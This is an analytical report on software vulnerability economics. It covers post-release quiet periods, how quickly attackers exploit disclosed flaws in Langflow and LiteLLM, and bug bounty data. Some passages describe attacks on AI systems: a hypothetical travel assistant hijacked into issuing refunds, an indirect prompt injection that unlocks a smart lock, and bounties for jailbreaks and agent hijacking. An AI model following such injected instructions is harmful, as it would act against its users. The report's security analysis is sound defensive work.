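Clustering on this scale would account for nearly all of the effect, and Clark and colleagues don't describe merging related reports. They suggest that finding one flaw may teach people how to find the next, give them tools, or attract others like "blood in the water", but they left it to future work to determine which. If any of these is the main cause, the quiet period ends with the first discovery, whether that takes a week or two years, and the product's age matters much less.

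### Disclosure and attack

These data don't include vulnerabilities that attackers find and keep secret, so a release could be under attack throughout its quiet period. Attacks could also begin later than the data suggest, because many vulnerabilities become public long before criminals make much use of them.

Arbaugh and colleagues examined the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents in CERT/CC's records from 1996 to 1999. One was in phf, a small program that came with popular web servers and let visitors search a staff directory. Jennifer Myers disclosed the flaw on 5 February 1996, and advisories explaining how to fix it appeared within weeks. In June, someone released a script to exploit it. Reported break-ins didn't increase much until August, six months after the disclosure, and they continued until November 1998. In the other two cases, too, large numbers of break-ins came only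 after someone had automated the attack.

The three cases were chosen because they are extreme, and the records cover only victims who chose to report. But they show that a product's first public vulnerability and its first wave of attacks can be half a year apart. The quiet period for phf ended in February if measured by disclosure, but most people running it would have noticed nothing until late summer.

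### More users or more knowledge?

Even if disclosures tracked attacks perfectly, the honeymoon could have two explanations. Attackers may need time to learn a new release, or they may wait until enough people use it. Attackers' knowledge and the number of users both grow in the months after a launch, and Clark and colleagues have no data on user numbers to separate the two effects. Windows XP, for instance, had fewer reported vulnerabilities in its first year than six years later, but by then attackers knew it better and it had had years to gain users.

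Alhazmi and Malaiya (2005), in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, built their model on the second explanation. They reasoned that few people examine a new operating system closely, that more do so as its market share grows, and that interest fades when a newer version replaces it. Their equation is

dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

where Ω is the number of vulnerabilities found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A is a constant that sets the pace. If B is 100, the rate of discovery is 99A when people have found one vulnerability, 2,500A when they have found 50, and 99A again when only one remains. A graph of the running total is S-shaped, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end.

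Alhazmi and Malaiya compared this curve with four other models on three operating systems. This curve was the only one that fitted Windows 95, which had by then gone through nearly its whole life. It also gave the best fit for Red Hat Linux 6.2, though three of the others were acceptable. A simpler model with a nearly steady rate did better for Windows XP, whose vulnerabilities had come at a fairly even pace from the beginning. They note that the slow early phase may be hard to see when publicity before the launch leads people to adopt a system quickly. This would apply to a new chatbot from a famous company.

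The equation uses the number of vulnerabilities already found as a proxy for popularity and doesn't include the number of users, so its good fits don't show that users cause the S-shaped curve. The same curve would appear if the number of users never changed and each discovery made the next one easier.

Alhazmi and Malaiya proposed another model that does use the number of users, to measure how much effort people put into searching. Ozment sees no evidence that the number of users measures this effort well. People who hunt for vulnerabilities aren't a fixed share of a product's users, and they may prefer whatever is in the news. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of people making them. That suggests effort matters a great deal, although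 a rise in reported flaws could also have brought in more people to fix them.

Ozment also objects that a curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, and that most of these models assume the code never changes. Developers keep adding features that bring new flaws, so a count that mixes old and new code may rise for reasons unrelated to attackers. In an earlier study of OpenBSD, *Software Security Growth Modeling* (2005), Ozment found that growth models passed their tests only after he removed reports that depended on one another.

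### Later evidence

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked at four operating systems and found that the rate of vulnerability discovery declined over time only in Red Hat Linux. He could not rule out that people would keep finding vulnerabilities in old code at the same rate indefinitely, in which case fixing them would do little good.

Ozment and Schechter responded with better data, tracing each of 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A model that fitted the data implied that people had found about two-thirds of all the old vulnerabilities by the end. The decline was slow, since half of the old vulnerabilities that people found had lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter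 also could not measure how hard people searched, so part of the decline could be due to less searching.

Their data also allow a rough check for a honeymoon period. The other 53 vulnerabilities arrived with new code in later versions, which came out about every six months. Eight were found in the first six months after the version that introduced them, seven in the next six months, and seven in the six months after that. The pace was steady, with neither the early rush that engineers would expect nor a quiet period. However, the numbers are small, and six-month counts could hide a lull of three or four months.

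In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities. They conclude that both products became more secure with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. Age seems to improve security mainly because people keep removing old flaws.

*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to repeating the honeymoon study, though it isn't independent, since three of its four authors also worked on the original. In June 2011 Mozilla began releasing a new version of Firefox every six weeks, adding an average of 290,000 lines of code each time. It also maintained a version for large organisations that received little except security patches. Both versions came from the same code, and Firefox already had a huge number of users, so the comparison is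 less affected by a new product slowly gaining users.

While the two versions existed side by side, people disclosed 465 vulnerabilities in them. All of these affected the fast version, and 420, or about 90%, also affected the slow one, so they were in code that the two shared. About a tenth of the fast version's code changed with every release, and Mozilla brought the two back together only once a year. The new code therefore seems to have produced fewer known vulnerabilities than its size would suggest, which fits the idea that attackers need time to learn new code.

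Mozilla's procedures could explain some of this. It keeps the details of a vulnerability private until it has a patch, so a flaw that someone finds in a new version may become public only after the next version has replaced it. Mozilla also publishes its code during the 18 weeks of development and testing, which gives people time to find the easy flaws before the release.

The study's figures on how quickly vulnerabilities became public give less support to a honeymoon period. Of the vulnerabilities that originated in Firefox's rapid-release versions, 41.5% became public while the release that introduced them was still current. Clark and colleagues consider this low, but it is high compared with what a later estimate by Shi and colleagues would imply. They estimated that half of Firefox's vulnerabilities lasted more than 308 days, so at a constant rate of discovery only about 9% would be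 found in the first six weeks. The 41.5% is probably too high, because the study ended before vulnerabilities that took longer to find could be included, but it still gives little reason to think that new code was safe for long. Disclosures for Firefox as a whole also rose after the switch to rapid releases, from an average of 22 every six weeks to 30, though most of them concerned older code.

Vulnerabilities don't clearly show the early rush of discoveries that engineers expect with ordinary bugs. The evidence for a real lull after release is weaker. Many releases went months without a public vulnerability, but a steady rate of discovery with some clustering would produce much the same record.

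### New products on familiar models

These studies all concern conventional software, but some of their findings might carry over to AI systems. Suppose a start-up launches a travel assistant built on a language model that a large developer released a year ago. As with the small assistant in the break-even example, attackers may already have a method that works on the model. The start-up is then in much the same position as a company that ships software with a known flaw, and those releases had no quiet period. The method may fail on the travel assistant, since attacks don't always transfer from one AI system to another, but it gives attackers a good place to start.

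Attackers are less familiar with the start-up's own work. An attacker may know how to make the model follow his instructions without knowing that this assistant can issue refunds, or that it never checks whether a refund goes back to the original card. The new parts of the product could therefore have a quiet period even though the model does not. That period might be short, because an attacker may be able to learn what the assistant can do by asking it.

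The two explanations for the honeymoon also lead to different forecasts for the travel assistant. If attackers mainly need familiarity with their target, being new will give the assistant little protection, however few customers it has, because its model is already well known. If they mainly wait for users, they may ignore it until it is popular, although an attack meant for other assistants could still reach it.

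Training a new model is closer to putting out a major software release, and major releases had the longest quiet periods relative to what followed. But attackers still communicate with the new model in ordinary language, so much of what they know about fooling earlier models may still be useful. Frequent updates to the product around the model may not help much either. Firefox changed constantly, but most of its known vulnerabilities were in the parts that had stayed the same.

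A start-up that hears of no successful attacks in its first three months has learned little about how secure its assistant is. Half of the releases in the honeymoon study went 110 days or more without a public vulnerability, and the first vulnerability made public had usually been in the product since an earlier version.

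## How soon do attackers use a known weakness?

Once someone publishes a vulnerability, attackers no longer have to find it. They still need an exploit that works reliably on other people's machines, which the owners can patch in the meantime. Allodi and colleagues think most attackers are "work-averse" and don't build a new exploit while an old one still earns enough. Standard security advice is to fix every severe flaw on the assumption that someone will eventually exploit it, which Allodi and colleagues think overestimates how hard most attackers want to work.

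### The work-averse attacker

The model covers mass attackers, who mostly get their exploits from a shared underground market. Let N be the number of machines they might target and θ the share of those machines that their current exploits work on. Owners patch or otherwise protect their machines at a rate λ. After time t, the number still open to attack is

Nθe^(−λt)

The factor e^(−λt) is the fraction of vulnerable machines that are still unprotected. It starts at 1 and shrinks by the same proportion every month. Suppose 20% of 10 million machines are vulnerable, so attackers start with 2 million targets. Allodi and colleagues cite a finding that patching 90% of vulnerable systems can take more than six months. If it takes exactly six months, λ is about 4.6 per year, and attackers have 200,000 targets left by then and 20,000 after a year.

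A new exploit can add machines to this pool, but it has a high fixed cost C, while keeping an old exploit running costs very little by comparison. θ′ is the share of machines that attackers could reach with the old and new exploits together. If both exploits work on the same version of the same program, they reach the same machines, so θ′ − θ is zero and attackers in the model have no reason to pay for the new one.

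The paper's formula for the best time to add a new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ))(θ′ − θ)N]

where r is the revenue per machine and δ is the attacker's discount rate, or how strongly he prefers money now to money later. He waits longer if the exploit is expensive, and less long if each machine earns more or the exploit reaches more new machines.

The case for waiting is weaker than the formula makes it look. In the paper's profit equation, a new exploit adds machines without changing what the old one earns. An attacker who maximised that profit would build the new exploit at once if it would pay for itself, and otherwise never. The delay comes from an extra condition that Allodi and colleagues place on the marginal profit. Waiting would make more sense if attackers had limited time and could run only one campaign properly, which seems plausible.

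The paper predicts that mass attackers will exploit only one vulnerability in each version of a program and will mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit. It also predicts that they will be slow to take up new ones, with a gap of at least about 100 days.

### Two million records

To test this, Allodi and colleagues used data that Symantec's security products had collected from more than a million machines, covering up to three years for each. They checked whether the second of two attacks on the same machine used the same vulnerability as the first. Grouping similar pairs of attacks gave them about 2.3 million observations.

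The second attack usually used the same vulnerability as the first in all four types of software examined. Among the remaining cases, the model predicts that a new vulnerability in a different version will be more common than a new one in the same version. This was true for plug-ins. For servers the two were too close to separate, and for office software neither occurred. For Internet Explorer the order was reversed because of a single pair of flaws in version 7 whose exploits were nearly identical. Leaving out that pair fits the theory, since copying an earlier exploit takes almost no effort, although it is usually suspect to leave out an awkward case after seeing the results.

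Attackers were also slow to switch exploits. A repeat attack was more likely to use the old vulnerability than a new one until about 800 days had passed. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

The main regression estimates how the number of machines attacked depends on the delay between the two attacks and on the second vulnerability. It controls for the user's region, changes to the user's system and how often the user is attacked.

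| | Coefficient | Machines attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra year between attacks | −0.091 | 9% fewer |
| Second vulnerability is easy to exploit | −0.464 | 37% fewer |
| Second vulnerability has a high impact | 0.236 | 27% more |
| Its impact is higher than the first one's | −0.209 | 19% fewer |

All four signs match the model, although two change in some versions without the controls. Allodi and colleagues explain the second row by reasoning that a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to recover its cost, though we might expect attackers to use easy exploits on more machines. This makes the regression a rather indirect test of whether attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities.

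The first row fits the model less well. In the equation behind the regression, the coefficient on delay is −λ, so λ would be about 0.09 per year. At that rate, the pool of vulnerable machines would take more than seven years to halve, whereas patching in the earlier example was about fifty times faster. Attackers apparently keep using old exploits long after most owners have patched. This makes sense if another attempt takes almost no effort, but it suggests that the shrinking pool has little effect on when they stop.

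The regression explains 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and less than 2% without the controls. The records don't identify the attackers, so the two attacks in a pair may come from different people. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might be slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. Security software recognises familiar attacks more easily than new ones, which would make old exploits look more common, relative to new ones, than they were.

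### Most vulnerabilities are never attacked

The evidence that attackers are selective is better. Allodi and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks on web users used only about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, or 0.2%.

A more recent count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which tracks evidence of exploitation for vulnerabilities with a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known flaw. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 vulnerabilities first known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the CVEs published in the period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Many of the 495 were years old, so the 1.4% isn't strictly the share of new vulnerabilities that attackers used. The ratio can also fall simply because more vulnerabilities are published. Still, both counts imply that attackers don't exploit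 the great majority of vulnerabilities.

### A mean of minus seven days

Other statistics seem to describe much faster attackers. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, measures time to exploit from the release of a patch to the first known attack. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz, and to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates a mean of −7 days for 2025, which means the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

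A negative mean means that, on average, attackers used these vulnerabilities before a patch existed, but not necessarily that they typically did so a week before. For example, if attackers exploit six flaws 20 days before the patch and four others 5, 10, 15 and 20 days after it, the mean is −7 days, although none of the ten attacks began in the week before a patch.

The mean also combines "zero-days", which are flaws exploited before there is a patch, with flaws exploited afterwards. Attackers who exploit a zero-day usually aren't reacting to an announcement, but found the flaw themselves or got it from someone who had. If zero-days become more common, the mean falls even if attackers take as long as ever to exploit published flaws. In 2023, zero-days already made up 97 of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities that Mandiant analysed, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols,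 2024). Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that the other 41 were most likely to be exploited within a month of the patch.

VulnCheck's figures show much slower exploitation. They measure the time from the CVE's publication, rather than the patch's release, to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The percentages below come from the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

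| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 2 years later | 10% | 11% |
| More than 2 years later | 26% | 19% |

In both periods, more than 60% of the vulnerabilities had no known exploitation until over a month after publication. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the share exploited on or before the first day was also 23.6% in 2024, so it rose for a year and then fell back.

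A third measure does show attackers speeding up. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives the time until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. Part of the drop may be due to the agency working faster.

### Why the figures differ

These times cover only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. If researchers publish 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers use 14 of them, the average time to exploit is based on those 14. The average can therefore be very short even when attackers leave almost all published vulnerabilities unused.

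The choice of sample also affects the average time to exploitation. Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered flaws disclosed in 2023 and came out in October 2024, so it could not include any that attackers first used after that. Averages calculated this way are biased towards fast cases, especially for the most recent years. VulnCheck instead groups vulnerabilities by the year in which exploitation was first reported, so it includes old ones. But its dates can make exploitation look slower than it was, since attackers may have used an old flaw for years before anyone noticed.

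Mandiant also studies different attackers from Allodi and colleagues. The metrics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) come from investigations of "targeted attack activity", and Kutscher describes espionage groups that break into routers and other network devices to stay hidden for months. A spy who needs to get into one ministry can't wait for an old exploit to stop making money before switching to a new one, especially if the ministry has already patched the flaw.

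Criminals also use zero-days. In 2025 a group that Mandiant suspects is the gang FIN11 used one in Oracle's business software to steal companies' documents, then demanded money. The group had many victims, but each one might pay a large ransom, which by the break-even rule can justify an expensive exploit.

Time to exploit is measured up to the first known attack, which may be the work of one person. Mass attacks can come months later, as they did with the phf web server flaw. The work-averse model describes those later attacks, which matter more to most owners of ordinary machines. But a company that holds something unusually valuable has reason to worry about the first attacker.

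### Langflow and LiteLLM

Some of the fastest recent cases involve software that companies use to run AI systems. Langflow is a popular open-source tool for building AI agents. On 17 March 2026 its GitHub page carried an advisory about CVE-2026-33017, a flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed Langflow server with a single web request and no password.

The security company Sysdig set up vulnerable decoy servers within hours of the advisory. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attempt to exploit the flaw came about 20 hours after the advisory was published. Nobody had published an exploit, but the advisory explained where the flaw was and how to inject code. Within 25 hours, an attacker had begun copying out a decoy's settings, which on a real installation typically include database passwords and keys for AI and cloud services. Attacks came from six internet addresses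 in the first 48 hours, although Sysdig thinks four probably belonged to one operator and two to another.

LiteLLM is a gateway through which a company's programs can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, so it holds the company's keys to all of them. Anyone connecting to it must present a separate key. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-42208, LiteLLM inserted this key directly into a database query, so an attacker could send part of a query instead of a key and read the database. Dholakia and Jaffer write in *Security Update* that they learned of the flaw through LiteLLM's bug bounty and released a fix before publishing the advisory.

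Clark (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-42208* that Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit this LiteLLM weakness on 26 April, 36 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's global database. The developers had published the advisory on LiteLLM's own page on 20 April, so anyone watching that page could have known about the weakness more than five days before the attempt. The attacker directly targeted the three tables that hold keys, provider credentials and settings, and corrected the unusual capitalisation of one table's name when the first query failed. Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker used any keys afterwards, and Clark calls the episode "not a confirmed compromise".

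Attackers can easily make money from both tools. Clark notes that a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit. A thief can sell the key or run models at the owner's expense, without needing a money mule. The servers' computing power is also valuable. In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026) followed two attackers who broke into VulnCheck's decoy Langflow servers. One harvested credentials, while the other mined cryptocurrency and used the server to look for more targets.

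They are also easy to reach, because Langflow's design encourages people to put it on the internet so that others can try what they have built. Sysdig suspects that many of the people who install it work in data science teams that patch more slowly than a company's main IT staff.

### Old exploits against new tools

Attackers of AI software still seem to avoid unnecessary work. In June 2026, Sysdig watched someone attack a Langflow server with both the March flaw and a newer one, CVE-2026-55255, which has a higher official severity score. *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255* (Clark, 2026) reports two requests using the newer flaw and about five waves of attacks using the older one. To use the newer flaw, an attacker needs a login and the random identifier of another user's project, and on a server that a company runs for itself, the attacker gains nothing beyond what the March flaw already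 gives.

Attackers also keep using older exploits. In April 2026 the cryptocurrency miner got in through CVE-2025-3248, a Langflow flaw that VulnCheck had listed as exploited a year earlier. Trend Micro had found criminals using public exploit code for that flaw to add Langflow servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

The prediction of one exploit per software version fits the evidence less well. Reiter and colleagues list 12 Langflow vulnerabilities that attackers have used, 11 of them first recorded as exploited in 2026. The miner used two on the same server. This is consistent with the model if exploits for Langflow take very little work to build, as the second Internet Explorer exploit did. The March flaw certainly took little work to exploit. But if a few hours' work is enough for many AI tools, the fixed effort of building an exploit will do little to delay attackers.

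### Is there any grace period?

The Langflow case shows that a company running a popular tool open to the internet can't count on a safe period after disclosure, at least if the flaw can be exploited without a password. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to deploy a patch at about 20 days. A company that took that long to patch the March flaw would have been exposed for about 19 days after the first attack.

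A few fast cases can't show that attackers usually exploit flaws in AI software this quickly. Security companies have more reason to write about a flaw that attackers used within a day than about one that nobody used. To estimate the usual delay, researchers would need to examine every advisory for a defined set of AI tools, including advisories for flaws with no known attack.

The 2026 surge in exploited Langflow flaws is similarly hard to interpret, because VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys that year and was bound to see more exploitation. One flaw on its list has a CVE number from 2024 but no recorded exploitation until August 2026. Attackers may have ignored it until then or used it earlier without being detected.

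## What do bug bounties show about effort, reward and time?

Neither the counts of exploited Langflow flaws nor the honeymoon data show how many people were looking for flaws or how hard they tried. Bug bounties fill part of that gap, because a programme's records can show when it opened, when each valid report came in, what the company paid and how many people took part. Criminals seldom leave comparable records, but like bounty hunters they have to pick a target, put time into it and risk earning nothing.

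A company pays a bounty hunter for proving that a flaw exists, so, unlike a criminal, she never has to turn access into cash. She may also look for different flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Firefox and the browser code behind Chrome, found significant differences between the flaws that outside hunters reported and those that attackers exploited. Bounty data are therefore better evidence of how money and novelty affect the search for flaws than of which flaws criminals will use.

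### Two browsers, two ways of paying

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of rewards for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards, an average of about $1,160 each, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190, an average of about $3,000. Outside bug hunters found 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

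Google therefore got more than two and a half times as many flaws for nearly the same money. Finifter and colleagues found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome, so a shortage of serious flaws in Firefox can't explain the difference. The payment scheme may matter, since Mozilla paid a fixed amount, whereas Google usually paid little but offered a chance of much more. But with only two programmes, we can't separate the effect of the payment scheme from the effects of other differences between the browsers.

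Both companies got a little work from many people. In both programmes, the typical recipient had earned one reward, and bug hunting rarely paid as well as a full-time job. Network Computing quotes the study's estimate that each programme cost about as much as one member of a browser security team.

### Why reports come in a burst

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015), in *An Empirical Study of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems*, examined public records from Wooyun, a Chinese platform for reporting flaws in websites, and HackerOne, an American company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Both platforms' communities of researchers kept growing, but many organisations on HackerOne received fewer reports over time. Organisations that paid more tended to receive more reports.

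A community can grow while individual programmes decline if its members keep moving on. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, looked for this movement in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, using rewards paid up to February 2016. Reports typically peaked within weeks of a programme's launch. Afterwards the rate of discovery fell roughly as

t^(−0.4)

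where t is the time since launch. On this curve, a programme that received 100 reports in its first week would get about 40 in its tenth week and 21 in its fifty-second.

Maillart and colleagues write that the initial peak accounts for most discoveries, but if the curve held from the first week, the first four weeks of a two-year programme would bring in only about 11% of the reports. Either the peak rises well above the curve, or it is smaller than they suggest. Some programmes didn't follow the pattern at all. Twitter received reports at an almost constant rate, and the peak at VKontakte, a Russian social network, came months after launch.

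Falling returns give researchers who have found a few flaws at one company a reason to take their skills to another. Maillart and colleagues calculated the expected payoff for a given number of finds, k, by multiplying how often researchers reached that number by the total reward for that many. Within one programme, this payoff fell as k^(−0.45), so at the tenth find it was about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programmes together, it rose slowly, as k^0.19. The frequencies don't separate researchers who failed to find another flaw from those who stopped looking, so they don't measure how much harder the search became.

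New programmes also seem to draw people away from existing ones. In a regression on 1,212 monthly observations, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. The oldest programmes lost least, although Maillart and colleagues had expected them to lose most. When the regression controls for each programme's fixed characteristics, the effect disappears once a programme is about 16 months old, perhaps because the people who care most about novelty have already left by then.

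The timing of researchers' attention can determine whether a product's record of reported flaws starts with many reports or few. Consider an invented example in which a product has 200 flaws, and each researcher who spends a month on it has a 0.5% chance of finding any particular one. In one case, the company announces a bounty at launch, so many researchers join early and then leave for newer programmes. In the other, there is no announcement and the number of researchers grows slowly. The total effort is the same in both cases.

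| Month | Researchers, bounty at launch | Flaws found | Researchers, slow growth | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 79 | 25 | 24 |
| 2 | 50 | 27 | 25 | 21 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 50 | 35 |
| 4 | 25 | 10 | 100 | 48 |

The same product seems to have an early rush of reports in one case and a quiet period in the other. But the number of flaws found per researcher falls in both, from 0.79 to 0.39 with the bounty and from 0.94 to 0.48 without it. To tell whether its product is getting harder to break, a company should therefore divide the number of reports by the number of people searching.

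Reports peak within weeks of a bounty opening, which would be unlikely if newcomers needed months to learn a product. This suggests that many products have a honeymoon because few people are looking for flaws, rather than because attackers don't know the products well. However, Twitter and others had been running for years when their bounties opened, so researchers may already have known the sites well, or have saved up flaws until someone would pay for them.

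### What AI companies pay for

Google used to pay for AI flaws through its abuse programme, where rewards ranged from $100 to $13,337, according to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. By October 2025, when it opened a separate AI programme, it had paid more than $430,000 for such flaws. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* notes that the new programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. Yet Google's examples of flaws that qualify include an indirect prompt injection that unlocks a user's smart lock, according to Particle News. The company apparently won't pay for fooling a model unless the trick leads to concrete harm.

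In March 2026, OpenAI added a safety programme to its existing bug bounty for conventional security flaws. SecurityWeek reports that the new programme covers hidden instructions that hijack an agent or steal data, and harmful actions by OpenAI's agents. It similarly excludes jailbreaks that only make a model respond rudely or give information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

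Blockchain News adds that a prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify for a reward from OpenAI's programme. This rule saves staff from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it excludes a hidden instruction that works once in a hundred tries, which could still be very profitable if millions of assistants read it. Records of rewards will therefore tend to miss attacks that are unreliable but easy to repeat.

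OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through separate contests on dangerous biology. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for a prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its questions. OpenAI may have offered as much for fewer answers because it thought the newer model was harder to break. But the five questions may also have been harder, and the later contest covered the model only inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

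### Counting reports about AI

HackerOne, which lists Anthropic among its customers, publishes the most widely quoted figures on AI flaws. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025, and HackerOne (2026) covers the next twelve months. Some of the later figures come from Zorz's (2026) interview with HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. The last row of the table divides the growth in reports by the growth in programmes.

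| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Period of growth | One year | Two years |
| Valid AI reports | Up 210% | Up 222% |
| Programmes covering AI | Up 270% | Doubled |
| Valid AI reports per programme | Down 16% | Up 61% |

Whether the average programme received more AI reports or fewer depends on which edition we use. If the definitions had stayed the same, valid AI reports would have grown by only about 4% in the latest year, and the number of programmes covering AI would have fallen by nearly half. That fall is hard to believe, so HackerOne probably changed what it counts. The 2025 total of 1,121 programmes included any that had received a valid AI report, even if AI wasn't in its scope, whereas Sprague spoke only of programmes with AI in scope.

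The share of surveyed researchers who focused on AI also rose, from 9% to 19% in the 2025 report. If the total number of researchers stayed about the same, about twice as many people were searching for AI bugs, which could account for much of a threefold rise in reports.

Companies paid more than $2.1 million for AI flaws in HackerOne's 2025 report year, according to SecurityBrief, only about 2.6% of the $81 million they paid in total. Spending on AI flaws rose 339%, faster than the number of valid AI reports, so the average payment per report rose about 42%. Valid reports of all kinds grew 9% between the two editions of HackerOne's report, from 84,900 to 92,194.

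The most quoted number, from the 2025 edition, is a 540% rise in valid reports of prompt injection. This percentage means little without the starting count, since a rise from 10 to 64 and a rise from 1,000 to 6,400 are both 540%. In March 2026, HackerOne launched a paid testing service under a headline that applied the 540% to "AI vulnerabilities" in general, although by its own count those had risen by 210%.

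Counts of prompt injections also depend on how different two injections must be to count separately. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many findings may be the same attack repeated. A valid report proves only that an attack could work, not that any criminal has used it. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first among the risks to language models. Coker (2026) noted in the headline, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, that there had been few incidents.

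### Machine-written reports

Anyone can now ask an AI model to look for flaws and write up what it finds. HackerOne says its submissions reached a record in March 2026, 76% above a year earlier. Lee (2026), who runs HackerOne's operations, reports in *Navigating the AI Wave* that they were up 130% by the third quarter. Lee describes January 2026 as part of the "human-only submission era" and says the AI-driven surge began in February.

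The change was more gradual than that. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) tracks the share of people reporting flaws in WordPress software who say they used AI. That share was already 16% in late November 2025 and reached about 66% by April. An AI tool from XBOW had also topped HackerOne's US leaderboard with 285 reported flaws, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

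It isn't clear how many of the extra reports are worthless. HackerOne said in April that the share of findings it confirmed as exploitable had held steady at about 25%. If so, real discoveries rose along with worthless reports. But the 9% growth in valid reports over the year to June looks small beside the surge in submissions. Timing explains some of the difference, since the surge covered only the last five months of that year, and many reports may still have been waiting for review.

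Elastic, which makes search software, saw a sharper change. Its programme used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but it received more than 1,390 in the first half of 2026, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*. Elastic attributes the increase to AI, which lets people produce reports with almost no effort, and finds that its analysts spend most of their time on reports they end up dismissing. Elastic's software is unlikely to have become three or four times as valuable to attack within months. Evidently, reports can multiply when searching takes less effort, without a matching change in the target, as the rival explanation for rising attacks would predict.

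The best-known bounty to shut down was the one for curl, a free program that many devices use to transfer data. In May 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that he would ban anyone who sent in AI "slop", and Willison (2025) quotes him as saying he had not seen one valid report made with AI help. Stenberg also made reporters declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, reporters stopped admitting it after three or four reports, and people he banned could open new accounts. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he announced that the programme, which had run since April 2019, would stop on 31 January 2026.

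By then Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. AI had therefore gone from useless to useful for curl in under nine months, while the number of bad reports kept growing. Ending the rewards removed the money that attracted careless reporters, but it also meant that people who sent good reports were no longer paid.

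The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions in 2026, SecurityWeek reports. Others have tried to keep paying. HackerOne now checks the identity of anyone who submits to a bounty programme, and Lee writes that AI agents process close to half of all reports, mostly by closing obvious spam and duplicates. Elastic built a system that sorts reports for about $2 each, and its results match those of Elastic's human analysts 85% of the time.

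Another option is to charge for each report. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) relays a claim that Firedancer, a software project for the Solana cryptocurrency, has made reporters destroy one coin per submission since October. A coin was worth about $71 in late November. If a valid report earned $1,090, the average reward in HackerOne's 2025 edition, anyone with less than a 6.5% chance of being right would lose money on average by reporting. The fee would do little to deter someone who is right half the time.

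### What a higher reward can reveal

OpenAI's top reward for a security flaw rose from $20,000 in 2023 to $100,000, according to GReverse's *OpenAI's New Safety Program*. Serious flaws may have become harder to find, so researchers needed more money to keep looking. Successful attacks may also have become more damaging, since the company's products could do more and had more users. Or OpenAI may have been able to afford a larger sum and liked the publicity. We can't tell from the reward alone which of these explanations is right, and all of them could be.

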